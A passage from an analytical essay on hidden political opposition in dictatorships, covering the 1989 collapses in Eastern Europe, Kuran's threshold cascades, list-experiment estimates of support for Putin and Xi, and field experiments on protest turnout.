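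Many Romanians came to believe that the revolution had been a coup. Two French journalists, Radu Portocala and Olivier Weber, argued that the Securitate had deliberately spread news of the pastor's eviction weeks in advance to prepare a revolt against Ceauşescu. Hall answers that the date was no secret, since the church authorities had told Tökés and he had announced it from the pulpit. This removes the journalists' main clue but doesn't exclude a plot among officials who wanted to replace Ceauşescu, and former party officials did take power within hours. Some may have been conspiring and others simply saw an opening, but either way the party elite that had unanimously endorsed him in November included many people who were glad to be rid of him.

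The fighting after Ceauşescu fled is less well understood. More than 900 of the roughly 1,100 people who died were killed after he had gone. Hall argues that Securitate loyalists staged attacks and flooded the television station with false reports to make themselves look numerous. He describes this as Granovetter's threshold logic in reverse, because officers who had deserted Ceauşescu might return if they believed that others were returning. The shooting subsided after the new leaders executed the Ceauşescus on 25 December. In 2018, Romanian prosecutors charged Ion Iliescu, who had succeeded Ceauşescu as president, and alleged that he and his colleagues had spread the panic in which soldiers and civilians shot one another. In both accounts somebody was manipulating people's beliefs about what others were doing, but who did so is far from settled.

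### Did the rulers bring themselves down?

Kotkin and Gross argue in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that the opposition gets too much credit for the collapse. Early in 1989 the Czechoslovak security service counted no more than 500 active dissidents, with a core of about 60. They argue that the only real society in these countries was the establishment of party officials, policemen, officers and their families, some 5 to 7 percent of the population. This establishment controlled all the property and institutions but couldn't correct its mistakes. Officials promoted people less able than themselves and rewarded subordinates for false reports. Since the party allowed no legitimate way to complain, a strike over meat prices could become a crisis of the whole system. When Gorbachev changed the rules, these establishments either gave up or exposed themselves to what the book calls "political bank runs".

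Jeffrey Kopstein is also somewhat impatient with heroic accounts. In *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany*, he describes the standard story, in which intellectuals slowly rebuilt an independent society and then led everyone else against the state, as a comfortable one for the intellectuals who tell it.

Garton Ash, in The New York Review of Books, calls Kotkin's use of the bank run image for East Germany "little short of ludicrous". He accepts that the country was deep in debt to the West and that Honecker had hidden this from most of his colleagues. At the end of October 1989, Krenz's advisers told him how bad things were. But states live with heavy debts for decades, and Garton Ash thinks East Germany could have lasted for years if Moscow had kept supporting it. He also objects that depositors in a bank run only want their money, while the crowds in Prague wanted a different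 government and chanted for Havel to lead it. Civic Forum, the movement that formed around Havel that November, was improvised and chaotic, but it was still an organisation, and the general strike needed someone to call it.

Kotkin and Garton Ash disagree partly because they are describing different weeks. Kotkin is right that almost no organised opposition existed in East Germany or Czechoslovakia before the crowds appeared, and Garton Ash is right that organisations formed very quickly afterwards. A bank run is also more like Kuran's cascade than either of them acknowledges. Depositors run because others are running, so a bank can fail even though its loans are no worse than the day before. Kotkin's main contribution is to place the run inside the ruling party. The youth institute's figures support him, since the share of young party members who identified strongly with their party fell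 by 33 points in about three years. If the officials who would have had to give or carry out an order to shoot no longer believed in the regime, this helps to explain why Hackenberg's telephone call got no clear answer.

The economic part of the argument is harder to defend. Poor economies must have soured private opinion, and dependence on Western credit gave East Germany's leaders a reason not to shoot protesters. But the East German and Romanian governments lost control within six weeks of each other, even though East Germans lived better than anyone else in the bloc and Romanians lived among the worst. Romanians were poor partly because Ceauşescu had cut heating and food to pay off almost the entire foreign debt by the spring of 1989. Shortages had also lasted for decades without bringing down either government, so they can explain why people were unhappy, but not why they acted in the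 autumn of 1989.

### People who left and people who stayed

The exodus through Hungary does help explain the timing. The economist Albert Hirschman had long distinguished between exit (leaving an organisation or country one dislikes) and voice (trying to change it). He expected each to weaken the other, and East Germany fit this pattern for most of its history because its most discontented citizens went west. In 1993, however, he argued that the two had reinforced each other in 1989. Queues at embassies and trains full of refugees were so public that they shocked people who had no wish to leave. Some early marchers in Leipzig shouted that they wanted out, and others soon answered that they were staying.

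In Kuran's terms, leaving lets people show their private preference without living with the consequences at home, and they don't have to wait for enough of their neighbours to protest first. Those who stayed could watch the exodus on West German television, which 57 percent of East German apprentices saw every day by 1988. Leaving was also a more believable sign of discontent than grumbling, because it could mean giving up a flat and a profession for uncertain prospects. A poll that Lohmann cites found that, among those who left between August and November 1989, 35 percent of the job-seekers still had no work that winter, and 19 percent of all those polled were thinking of going back.

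Emigration can also weaken protest. The sociologist Steven Pfaff, working with Hyojoung Kim, compared East German counties and found that higher emigration went with more protest up to a point, beyond which it went with less. Kuran's model includes neither effect, because its citizens can only choose between government and opposition. Emigration therefore explains how a country with so few open dissidents acquired a visible opposition within a month, which hidden preferences alone do not. It is less useful for explaining events in Czechoslovakia and Romania, where governments also fell even though citizens could not count on getting a West German passport.

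### Why so many regimes fell in one season

Between June and December 1989 communist parties lost their monopoly of power in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. Something must have connected these collapses, because it is very unlikely that hidden opposition built up separately in each country and that unrelated local accidents set it off in all six at about the same time. If each regime had a 5 percent chance of falling in any given year, independently of the others, the chance of all six falling in 1989 would be about one in 64 million.

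The obvious connection is the Soviet guarantee, which had protected every one of these governments except perhaps Romania's until Gorbachev withdrew it from all of them at once. The communist parties of China, Vietnam and Cuba had won power on their own, and they kept it. Kuran's own model shows why the withdrawal would matter so much. In the numerical example of the woman who wants everything the opposition wants, siding with the government was worth 1.6 before counting its support, and her threshold was 20 percent. If fear of Soviet tanks accounted for 0.3 of that 1.6, losing that fear would lower her threshold to 5 percent. The man with a threshold of 60 percent would now join at 45. Every citizen in the bloc would move closer to protesting in the same few months, even if nobody's opinion of the government changed.

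Moscow's decision doesn't explain everything, because the regimes fell in sequence, and faster as the year went on. Garton Ash joked in Prague that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. People were learning from their neighbours, and Romania is the best evidence for this. It had no Soviet troops, and Ceauşescu had built his rule on keeping Moscow at a distance, so Hall considers the Soviet decision much less threatening to him than to the other leaders. But his regime resembled the others enough for Romanians to draw conclusions from their fall. People in Timişoara, some fifty miles from the Hungarian and Yugoslav borders, could watch both countries' television. Even the Romanian press, which suppressed the news, printed dry notices about unscheduled changes of leadership in other communist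 parties.

False reports, like true ones, could embolden people to protest. After the police beat students in Prague on 17 November, Radio Free Europe wrongly reported that one of them, Martin Šmíd, had died, and the report helped to enlarge the first crowds. Šmíd was alive and came home the next evening. Garton Ash cites the historian Mark Kramer, who found that change spread mainly from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe until 1988, in both directions in 1989, and mainly back into the Soviet Union after that.

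A shared shock and contagion between neighbours explain why the regimes fell so close together, which Kuran's basic model does not, because it covers only one country. But both explanations still depend on hidden opposition. Soviet protection could have kept these governments in power only if many people would otherwise have turned against them. In Poland, a secret ballot showed that they would. In June 1989 Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 seats in the new senate.

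Hidden opposition may also help explain why Gorbachev gave up the guarantee so readily. He thought that reformed communist parties could survive without it and that the changes would stop at the Soviet border. He had reports from several secret police forces, but none showed how little support those parties had. Gorbachev replied "Probably not" when the historian Robert Conquest asked him many years later whether he would have done the same had he known where it would lead.

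## Can hidden opposition be measured while a regime still stands?

To judge in 1988 what would happen if he withdrew the Soviet guarantee, Gorbachev needed to know about the opposition that Polish voters revealed in the June 1989 election. Dictatorships rarely hold such elections, and the East German youth institute could hand out anonymous questionnaires only because it belonged to the state. Everyone else has to rely on opinion polls, in which people who fear the government have little reason to tell a stranger that they dislike it. Political scientists have tried to get around this with a method that Judith Droitcour Miller introduced in a 1984 dissertation to study drug use. It lets people answer a dangerous question without revealing their answer to the interviewer.

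### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Suppose a researcher randomly splits twenty people into two groups of ten. The first group sees three harmless statements: "I own a bicycle", "I follow football" and "I visited the capital this year". They agree with an average of 1.2. The second group sees the same three statements plus a fourth, "I support the president", and agrees with an average of 1.8. Because the split was random, the second group should also agree with about 1.2 of the harmless statements. The remaining 0.6 must come from the fourth statement, so about 60 percent of people support the president.

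Suppose a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, puts support for a leader at 60 percent. If 90 percent say they support him when asked directly, then about 30 percent appear to be falsifying their preferences. The researcher can't tell which ones, because a woman who answers "two" may be counting her bicycle and her football team, not her support for the leader.

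Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that people are likely to misreport their views only when they have someone in mind, believe that person could learn their answer, know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. All four conditions usually hold when a pollster asks about a dictator. A list experiment is meant to remove the second condition, the belief that the answer could be learned, but it works only if respondents understand how the list protects them and trust that protection.

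Groups of ten are far too small in practice, because the harmless statements add a great deal of noise. If a share p of the country agrees with the sensitive statement, and N people take part in two equal groups, the variance of the estimate is

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

V is the variance of the number of harmless statements people agree with, and C is its covariance with agreement on the sensitive one. Blair and colleagues found that V is typically about 0.75 and C about 0.025. If half the country supports the president, the bracket is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, and nearly all of it comes from the harmless statements. For a direct question to which 60 percent answer yes, the bracket is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A list experiment therefore needs about 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. With 2,000 people, its margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with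 about 2 for the direct question.

Direct questions give more precise estimates than list experiments, but those estimates are biased if many people lie. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people comes closer to the truth only if lying distorts the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points. Showing that anyone is lying is harder. With 1,000 people, the distortion has to exceed 16 points before researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, so an ordinary list experiment would often miss the lying if a tenth of a country were hiding its opposition.

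Researchers can reduce the noise by giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on only one of them, which halves the variance. They can also choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them. Researchers studying an American vote on abortion cut the variance by 88 percent by using the official result, but this is little help where officials invent the results.

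Some answers also give people away. A man who has no bicycle, ignores football and stayed at home all year must answer "none" if he doesn't support the president, which reveals his view. If he is frightened, he will say "one", and the president will look more popular than he is. When the sensitive statement criticizes the regime, the highest total is the problem, because anyone who agrees with everything has admitted to dissent. In face-to-face interviews in China, some respondents counted the items on their fingers, which defeats the purpose of asking only for a total.

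The most troublesome weakness is that people may count less carefully as the list gets longer. If one person in the second group of ten loses track and reports one item too few, the total falls to 17 and the president's estimated support to 50 percent, even though nobody has hidden anything. Researchers call this artificial deflation, and it looks exactly like preference falsification. They can detect it with a placebo experiment, in which the added item is one nobody has a reason to lie about.

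### Putin and Castro

The most careful test of the method comes from Russia, where Frye, Gehlbach and two colleagues surveyed about 1,600 people in January 2015 and again in March. People in one group said how many politicians they supported on a list of three leaders of parties that the Kremlin tolerated. The other group's list also included Vladimir Putin. In January the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, and the difference puts Putin's support at 81 percent. Asked directly, 86 percent said they supported him. A second version, which listed Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin instead of the party leaders, put his support at 79 percent. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), the researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

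They repeated the experiments between November 2020 and June 2022, and this time the lists put Putin far below his poll ratings. But they had also asked about people whom Russians could safely admire or dislike, among them Fidel Castro. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, report these results, in percent:

| Date | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support by list | Gap |
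|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86 | 81 | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 63 | 40 and 44 | 23 and 19 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| March 2021 | Alexei Navalny | 22 | 23 | −1 |
| June 2021 | Putin (two lists) | 69 | 46 and 48 | 23 and 21 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84 | 63 | 21 |
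| June 2022 | Castro | 54 | 40 | 14 |

Frye and colleagues find it simpler to suppose that the lists understate support for everyone, and that Putin was about as popular as the polls indicated, than that the gap for Putin measured fear, though they don't claim to have proved it. If it did measure fear, Russians would have to be almost as afraid to admit disliking Fidel Castro, who was dead. They would also have to be pretending to support Grudinin, a businessman whom the Communists had run for president against Putin, while feeling free to say what they thought of Navalny, the opposition leader whom the government had arrested in January 2021.

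The figures support their argument a little further than they take it. In 2021, the lists showed 36 to 40 percent less support for Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin than people declared when asked directly, and 30 to 37 percent less for Putin in the same months. If lists deflate support in proportion to popularity, falsification isn't needed to explain Putin's gap. But the list for Navalny should then have shown about 14 percent, and it showed 23. His real support may therefore have been over a third, with some Russians hiding it. That inference is shaky, since each list estimate has a margin of error of 7 to 10 points and an earlier list had put him at 15 percent. Still, questions about the opposition may reveal hidden opposition in Russia better than questions about the president.

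Nobody knows why deflation grew so much after 2015. The polling firm had moved from paper to tablets and taken over dividing respondents into groups, but Frye and colleagues found no sign that it had divided them badly. In 2022 they also tried lists of statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" instead of politicians' names, and the gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

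These results cast doubt on the best-known estimate of hidden opposition to the invasion of Ukraine. Soon after the invasion began, several polls showed that up to 80 percent of Russians supported the war. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, found 68 percent support when they asked directly and 53 percent with a list. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, they recruited 3,000 adults through Toloka, a Russian online platform, and hid the war among four social policies. The 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but several of the gaps for placebo figures were at least as large. Online surveys may also err in the opposite direction, since a list seemed to inflate Putin's support in the online surveys that varied what Russians read about his popularity. So 15 points could be too high or too low, and deciding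 would have required a list with a placebo on the same platform.

The political scientist Henry Hale was more suspicious of an earlier surge, when Putin's approval rating rose within weeks from below 70 percent to above 80 after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. In *Authoritarian Rallying as a Reputational Cascade* (2022), Hale used a survey of the same Russians before and after the annexation, along with a list experiment. He concluded that a large share of those who rallied to Putin were misrepresenting their views to some degree, because television and social media had made support for him seem expected. This is Kuran's cascade working in a ruler's favour, as each new public supporter makes it more awkward for the rest to hold out.

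Hale and Frye's team may both be right. Frye and colleagues note that list experiments have generally found more falsification about voting for Putin than about supporting him. Some people who joined the rally out of caution in the spring of 2014 may also have come to support Putin sincerely by January 2015. Later survey experiments on his perceived popularity give little support for this, since reading that he was popular did not raise his support, while reading that he was unpopular lowered it. Careless counting can't explain all of what Hale found by comparing the same people over time, though people's memories of how they once voted can also change innocently.

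### Nearly everybody in China

Polls in China regularly find that around 90 percent of people support or trust the central government. Results from list experiments differ from those polls and from one another. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, estimated that between 16 and 22 percent of respondents were concealing their views, most often the wealthy, the urban, women and the young. In the version published the following year, the figure for confidence in the national government was 25 points. Nicholson and Huang (2023), in *Making the List*, found that Chinese people consistently overstate their trust in the government, but by only 5 to 14 points. The political scientist Wenfang Tang had earlier used a list experiment in a face-to-face survey and found no falsification. The harmless items on his list, such as going to a sports match every week,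 were things neighbours could check.

The largest gaps between direct answers and list estimates come from 2020. In June and again in November, a market research firm asked about 2,000 Chinese people political questions online, choosing them to match the census by age, sex, income and province. In June, 94 percent said they supported Xi Jinping when asked directly, but the list estimate was 65 to 70 percent. For the view that the government worked for the people, the direct figure was 91 percent and the list estimate about 65 percent. For the view that China's system of government was best, they were 86 percent and just over 50 percent.

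Some of that difference is probably deflation. The lists were made up of statements, and lists of that type lowered the estimate of Castro's support in Russia by 31 points, although the Russian interviews were face to face. Fear alone also doesn't easily explain the pattern, because the gap was widest on the most abstract question and narrowest on the one that named Xi, which should have been the most frightening. People who suspected online surveillance may not have trusted even the list when it mentioned him, in which case his real support was lower than 65 percent. Or many people may have no firm opinion about systems of government and say yes to a pollster out of politeness.

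A question about protest gives stronger evidence of fear. Of the 64 percent who said in June that they would not join a protest against the government, only 8 percent gave fear as their reason when asked directly. The rest said that they supported the government's policies. With the list, about 40 percent of respondents admitted to staying away out of fear. Deflation can't explain the gap, because it would have lowered that number. Careless answers might explain part of it, because if some people choose their number at random, the estimate moves towards 50 percent, whatever the question.

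The newest study, *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026), uses a 2015 survey to estimate how many Chinese people trust their local officials. The survey asked people how many groups on a list they trusted. Half the sample saw a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers, and the other half saw the same list plus county or district officials. Comparing the halves gave an estimate that 23.4 percent of the 12,156 respondents trusted the officials, with a margin of 5 points. A different survey in the same places a year earlier had asked people directly to rate such officials from 0 to 10, and 37.8 percent gave a rating of 6 or more. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the gap would change if a rating of 5 or 7 were the cutoff for trust.

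Li and colleagues focused more on what correlates with trust. When interviewers asked directly, people with health insurance or a state pension expressed more trust in local officials than people without, but this difference disappeared in the list experiment. Scholars had used differences like the one in the direct answers to argue that Chinese people support their government because it looks after them. The list results suggest that people who receive benefits may just be more willing to say what officials want to hear. If so, preference falsification can mislead scholars about why people support a regime as well as how many do.

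A comparison of earlier research on which Chinese people conceal their views found contradictions on age, education and party membership. One set of results showed more falsification among the better educated, while another showed it among both graduates and non-graduates. These contradictions make it harder to correct a poll by adjusting the answers of the groups most likely to lie.

### The average dictatorship

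Blair and colleagues tried to gather every list experiment run by the end of 2017. They found 264 that they could compare with a direct question, on subjects from racial prejudice to vote buying. In most fields people lied much less than researchers had expected, and on racial prejudice there was hardly any sign of concealment. The clearest exception was support for authoritarian regimes, which people overstated by an average of 14.2 points across 21 studies, according to the corrected figures. Another such study would have an even chance of finding a gap between 4.5 and 23.9 points. The range that should cover 95 percent of new studies runs from −14 to 42, so the average is a poor guide to any particular country.

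Blair and colleagues did this work before Frye's team published its results on Castro and Brezhnev, and some of the 14 points must be deflation. They also looked at 13 studies of criticism of authoritarian regimes, where about 8 points fewer people admitted to it when asked directly than when asked with a list. Here, as with the Chinese question about fear, deflation would have hidden the difference. This gap is therefore better evidence that people conceal dissent than the larger one in the 21 studies, although the uncertainty around it extends to zero.

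The studies make it likely that about a tenth of people in a typical surveyed dictatorship conceal opposition from pollsters. The share is probably higher in China and may have been close to zero in Russia in 2015. Any of these estimates could be off by more than 5 points. In almost every case, the list experiments still show about half the people or more supporting the government, so hidden opposition is far from universal.

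However, the surveys miss some of the people who matter most. The harshest governments don't let pollsters in, so nobody has run a list experiment in North Korea. Even in Russia, only 43 percent of the people approached in June 2022 agreed to take part. Those who refused may have been more hostile to Putin than those who took part, though the rate was already as low as 45 percent in November 2020, well before the war. Scholars have probably also pushed the average estimate up by not publishing list experiments in which they "found nothing".

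### Silence, and a purge in Shanghai

Because list experiments are noisy, some researchers have looked for signs of fear in ordinary polls. One method takes the share of people who refuse to answer questions about the government and subtracts the share who refuse harmless questions of similar difficulty. In the World Values Survey, which covers about 100 countries, this difference averages 2.2 points under authoritarian governments and 1.4 points in democracies. The difference is large in China, but in most dictatorships it is close to that in democracies. That might mean that people in most dictatorships are not especially afraid to speak.

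Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, argues that it means very little. He imagines a person choosing an answer from 1, the most critical, to 5, the one that the regime wants. Refusing to answer counts as 3, since a real supporter would have no reason to refuse. Each person weighs the danger d of departing from the regime's answer against his discomfort c at departing from his own, x. He does best to give the available answer closest to

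(5d + cx) / (d + c)

Suppose a man's honest answer is 1 and his discomfort at lying is 0.5. When the danger is 0.1, the formula gives about 1.7, so he gives a mildly critical answer of 2. When the danger is 0.5, it gives 3, and he says he doesn't know. When the danger is 0.9, it gives about 3.6, and he professes moderate support. More fear can therefore turn a "don't know" into false support for the government. In Shamaileh's simulation of 1,000 democracies and 1,000 autocracies with identical private opinions, the two kinds of state had almost the same average refusal rates, although people in the harsher autocracies lied far more.

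The argument depends on silence being risky. Where the authorities punish only open criticism, "I don't know" is a safe answer, and a fearful person need not claim to support the regime. Refusals would then be a fair sign of fear. But a researcher would first have to find out how people think the authorities treat silence, and frightened people may not answer that question honestly.

Comparing survey answers from before and after a sudden shock can reveal more than any single poll. In September 2006 the Chinese leadership dismissed Chen Liangyu, the party secretary of Shanghai, over the misuse of the city's pension fund. A nationwide survey happened to be under way, so *Lying or Believing?* (Jiang and Yang 2013) could compare answers from before and after the purge. It uses one measure of support based on politically sensitive questions and another based on less sensitive questions that normally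 moves with the first. After the purge, Shanghai residents' support rose sharply on the sensitive questions but fell on the less sensitive ones. They seem to have praised the authorities more because they had become more nervous of them.

This comparison has an advantage over list experiments, since any flaw in the questions was present both before and after the purge. But the two measures could have diverged without anyone lying. A Shanghai resident might sincerely have thought better of the national leaders for punishing a corrupt boss, and worse of how his own city was run. Jiang and Yang provide good evidence that a purge can change what people tell pollsters, but a weaker estimate of how many were lying beforehand, when the city was calm.

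### What rulers can find out

Rulers have more to lose than scholars do from misjudging public opinion, but their own repression makes it harder to judge. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more a ruler punishes dissent, the more praise he hears from everyone, and the less he can learn from it about who would stand by him in a crisis. Because Wintrobe's dictators can't tell who is loyal, they respond partly by overpaying the people they depend on, such as army officers, so that those people would lose by any change of ruler.

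Blair and colleagues describe the dilemma slightly differently. A ruler needs to know how unpopular he is, but he might fall if the public found out too. He therefore needs information that reaches him but not the public. Publishing an accurate poll would be dangerous because it would make his unpopularity common knowledge.

Communist parties built elaborate systems for getting information of this kind. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist who worked in the archives of several of these parties, argues in *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) that the parties went a long way towards solving the dilemma, and that this helps explain why single-party regimes tend to outlast other dictatorships. Informers and secret policemen reported what people said in queues and canteens, and citizens wrote in to complain about leaking roofs, rude officials and missing spare parts.

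Dimitrov thinks complaints were especially valuable because people volunteered them. Someone who complains about her roof tells the government what is wrong, where, and who is to blame, and shows that she still expects the government to fix it. Dimitrov found that complaints in Bulgaria dwindled in the 1980s although living conditions were not improving, and he reads this as a sign that people had given up on the party. A government that took the drop as evidence of contentment would have made the mistake that Shamaileh warns pollsters against. Complaints can fall because people are satisfied, frightened or resigned, and officials who want to report good news will choose the first explanation.

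The East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and well over 150,000 informers in a country of 16 million. In June 1989 it counted roughly 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members, about 60 of whom it regarded as the hard core. The count was probably close. On 31 August the minister, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether a revolt like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. The commander from Gera said no, because the Stasi was there to prevent one. The commander from Leipzig reported that the mood was rotten, even inside the party, but that the regime was firmly in control. The Monday marches began in Leipzig less than four weeks later.

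Mielke's case fits poorly with the simplest version of the dictator's dilemma. Despite the repression, his officers told him to his face that people were discontented, although the youth institute's director complained that other officials were embellishing their reports. But the Stasi did not learn how many of the discontented would march if they saw a few thousand others do it. No informer could have told Mielke this, because the future marchers did not know it either, as their surprise afterwards suggests.

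The Bulgarian party had good information but still lost its monopoly of power around the same time as the other Eastern European communist parties. The Chinese party collected similar information and survived. Dimitrov's argument explains how such regimes could last for decades and address many grievances before they spread, but it doesn't show that a well-informed regime can foresee or stop a cascade.

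### Why dislike does not show a readiness to act

Researchers face much the same limit as Mielke. If a list experiment puts a president's support at 60 percent, the other 40 percent would not say they support him, but they are not necessarily opponents. They include Havel's bored shopkeeper, who would hand in a blank ballot, and people who would like the president to go but fear what might replace him. A list experiment that measures only support cannot separate them from people who want a revolution. Lists about Navalny or protest come closer to doing so, but few researchers have run them.

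Suppose that all 40 percent are real opponents. Imagine two countries with 100 citizens each, where nobody protests and 40 people privately want the government gone. A perfect list experiment would give the same result in both, even though a small protest could spread in one and not in the other. In the first country, ten of the 40 will join a protest once it has 5 people, and the other 30 once it has 10. If five of those ten happen to turn up on the same evening, the other five join them, the protest reaches 10, and the remaining 30 follow. In the second country, each of the 40 will protest only if at least 50 people are already doing so. If five of them turn up, they will go home, and even all 40 together would be too few for any of them to stay.

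Pollsters could ask people how many others would have to be protesting before they joined, and could also hide that question in a list. But people may not know the answer. The Iranians Kurzman studied changed their plans from one day to the next, depending on what friends and relatives told them. Stated intentions may also be a poor guide to action. In the June 2020 survey in China, 22 percent of respondents said, when asked directly, that they would be willing to join a protest against the government. That share would equal more than 200 million adults, but no crowd of remotely that size has formed.

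## When does open opposition bring a regime down, and when does it fail?

People who tell a pollster they would protest may stay at home, and soldiers may shoot those who do march. Kuran's 1989 model covers neither problem in much detail. It assumes that each person who joins the opposition makes joining more attractive to the next, and it treats soldiers as citizens with extra influence.

### Does a bigger crowd attract people or put them off?

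For years, democrats in Hong Kong marched every 1 July against the rule of the Chinese Communist Party. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 march to test how people's expectations of turnout affect their own decision to march. A week beforehand, the researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to march and how many of the other students in the study they thought planned to, and paid them for accurate guesses. The true figure was 17 percent, and the average guess was close to that, but individual guesses varied widely. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all 1,234 students whether they had gone.

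Students who had guessed too low became less likely to march when they learned the truth, and students who had guessed too high became more likely, the opposite of what threshold models predict. Among the 873 students who had guessed too low, the news raised forecasts of how many fellow students would actually turn up by about 4.5 points, but attendance was 1.4 percent among those who got the news and 3.5 percent among similar students who did not. Among the 361 who had guessed too high, the news lowered forecasts by about 9.5 points, and attendance was 7.3 percent with the news and 0.9 percent without it. Economists call choices like these strategic substitutes, because each person does less when he expects others to do more. Threshold models assume strategic complements, where each person does more when he expects others to do more.

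The result depends on very few people, since the published percentages imply that only 37 of the students marched. Among students who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who were told the truth marched, compared with 1 of the 113 who were not told. Among those who had guessed too low, 8 of the 585 who were told the truth marched, compared with 10 of the 288 who were not told. The difference among those who guessed too low is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce one that large about once in thirteen tries. The difference among those who guessed too high is much harder to explain by chance.

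These students also had little to hide. Asked directly, 92 percent said they viewed the Communist Party unfavourably and 47 percent supported independence for Hong Kong, and a list experiment gave similar figures. They concealed only their support for political violence, which 22 percent admitted when asked directly and about 39 percent in the list experiment. The protest experiment therefore shows how open opponents decide whether to join a march, but not how people who have been applauding the government decide to stop.

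Cantoni and colleagues offer three reasons why students might prefer a smaller march. Some may have thought the movement needed a respectable turnout, which others could provide without them. Students also believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a crackdown. And a small march gives committed people a better chance to show their dedication. Students who joined the march after learning that it would be smaller than they expected had more anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers did.

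None of the three reasons applies equally everywhere. In the Soviet bloc before 1989, where the authorities were almost certain to punish a protest of any size, a larger crowd mainly meant less danger for each person in it. Cantoni and colleagues therefore expect people to be more willing to join a single uprising that will either topple a dictator or end in defeat if others are joining too. Even in Hong Kong, the 2016 march of 26,000 people was unusually small. *The Fundamental Determinants of Protest Participation* (Cantoni, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2022) reports survey data from a period when protests there ranged from tens of thousands of people to over a million. Students who stayed away from a routine march because others were going may have felt quite differently about one of these larger protests.

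In German experiments, expecting a large turnout encouraged some protesters and discouraged others. Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2021), in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, recruited likely protesters on Facebook before two rallies by the right-wing party AfD and the left-wing counter-protests. They showed each person a high or low official turnout forecast. A high forecast for their own side made left-wing supporters keener to go, by 0.17 standard deviations, and right-wing supporters less keen, by 0.15. The forecast for the opposing side made no difference. The researchers think this is because left-wing supporters had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its protests more and could expect most Germans to approve, while right-wing supporters could expect a bigger rally to bring them more scorn. People in a dictatorship may react like the right-wing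 supporters at first, until a crowd is large enough to show them that their neighbours' disapproval was never sincere.

Political canvassers behaved like the Hong Kong students. In *Political Activists as Freeriders*, the same four researchers told canvassers for a major European party how many of their colleagues planned to take part. Those who learned that the number was higher than they had believed canvassed less. In Chile, however, protesters seem to have needed others to join them. In *Collective Action in Networks*, González (2018) studied daily school attendance during the 2011 student movement and found that students skipped school on a protest day only when more than 40 percent of their network did too. They behaved much like Granovetter's rioters, although skipping school with friends is much easier than facing armed police.

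Some of the disagreement may come from how hard the protesters' goal is to achieve. *Similarity of Information in Games* (2026) reports a theoretical result that sharing similar information helps people coordinate but also tempts them to leave the work to others. It helps collective action when a regime is hard to overthrow and hinders it when the regime is easy to overthrow. On this reasoning, the Hong Kong students could rely on others because a respectable turnout was possible without them, whereas people trying to bring down a dictator rarely can.

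These findings suggest that some people have two thresholds, one for joining and one for leaving. Suppose that in Granovetter's crowd of 100, with thresholds from 0 to 99, each person goes home once the crowd is 30 larger than the number that brought him out. The man with a threshold of 10 joins when ten people are out and leaves when forty are. The protest stops growing at 30, when the boldest man goes home and someone more cautious takes his place. In the original model, all 100 people ended up rioting. A movement like this can persist for years, because members return when numbers fall, but it never grows large enough to frighten a government. Kuran's theory requires a period in which a growing crowd attracts more people than it puts off, and the evidence suggests that this is more likely during an attempt to overthrow a ruler than at an annual march.

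Correcting one person's beliefs in private is also a weak test of what happens in a crowded square. Esenaliev, Hager and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 5,200 women in Kyrgyzstan. In *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, they argue that people who learn how much support a cause has may still not act if they think everyone else remains misinformed. The Hong Kong students each learned a number on their own, while marchers in Leipzig saw the crowd and saw that others saw it too.

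Some models make the opposite simplification, that everybody is discontented and only fear keeps people quiet. Aguilar-Velázquez, Boyer and Boyer (2025), in *Modeling revolutions in networked societies*, built one with Tunisia in mind. In it, the spread of unrest depends on how many others each rebel brings out on average. If a rebel has ten contacts and an 8 percent chance of rousing each, that average is 0.8. Ignoring arrests, one spontaneous outburst then produces about five rebels in all before it dies out. At 12 percent the average is 1.2, and unrest grows. Rebels who meet also form new ties, which makes the change from calm to unrest more abrupt and harder to reverse. The model assumes that the police punish every rebel they detect, but in many real revolutions the police or the army gave way.

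### The private preferences of soldiers

Kuran gives influential people more weight when he calculates collective sentiment. Suppose soldiers and police are 1 percent of a country's population but carry half of the total weight. If 90 percent of civilians oppose the government and all the soldiers and police stay loyal, the opposition's share is 0.45, short of the half it needs to dominate. If a fifth of the soldiers and police change sides, the share rises to 0.55. This calculation understates their importance, because those who stop shooting also make it safer for every civilian to oppose the government openly.

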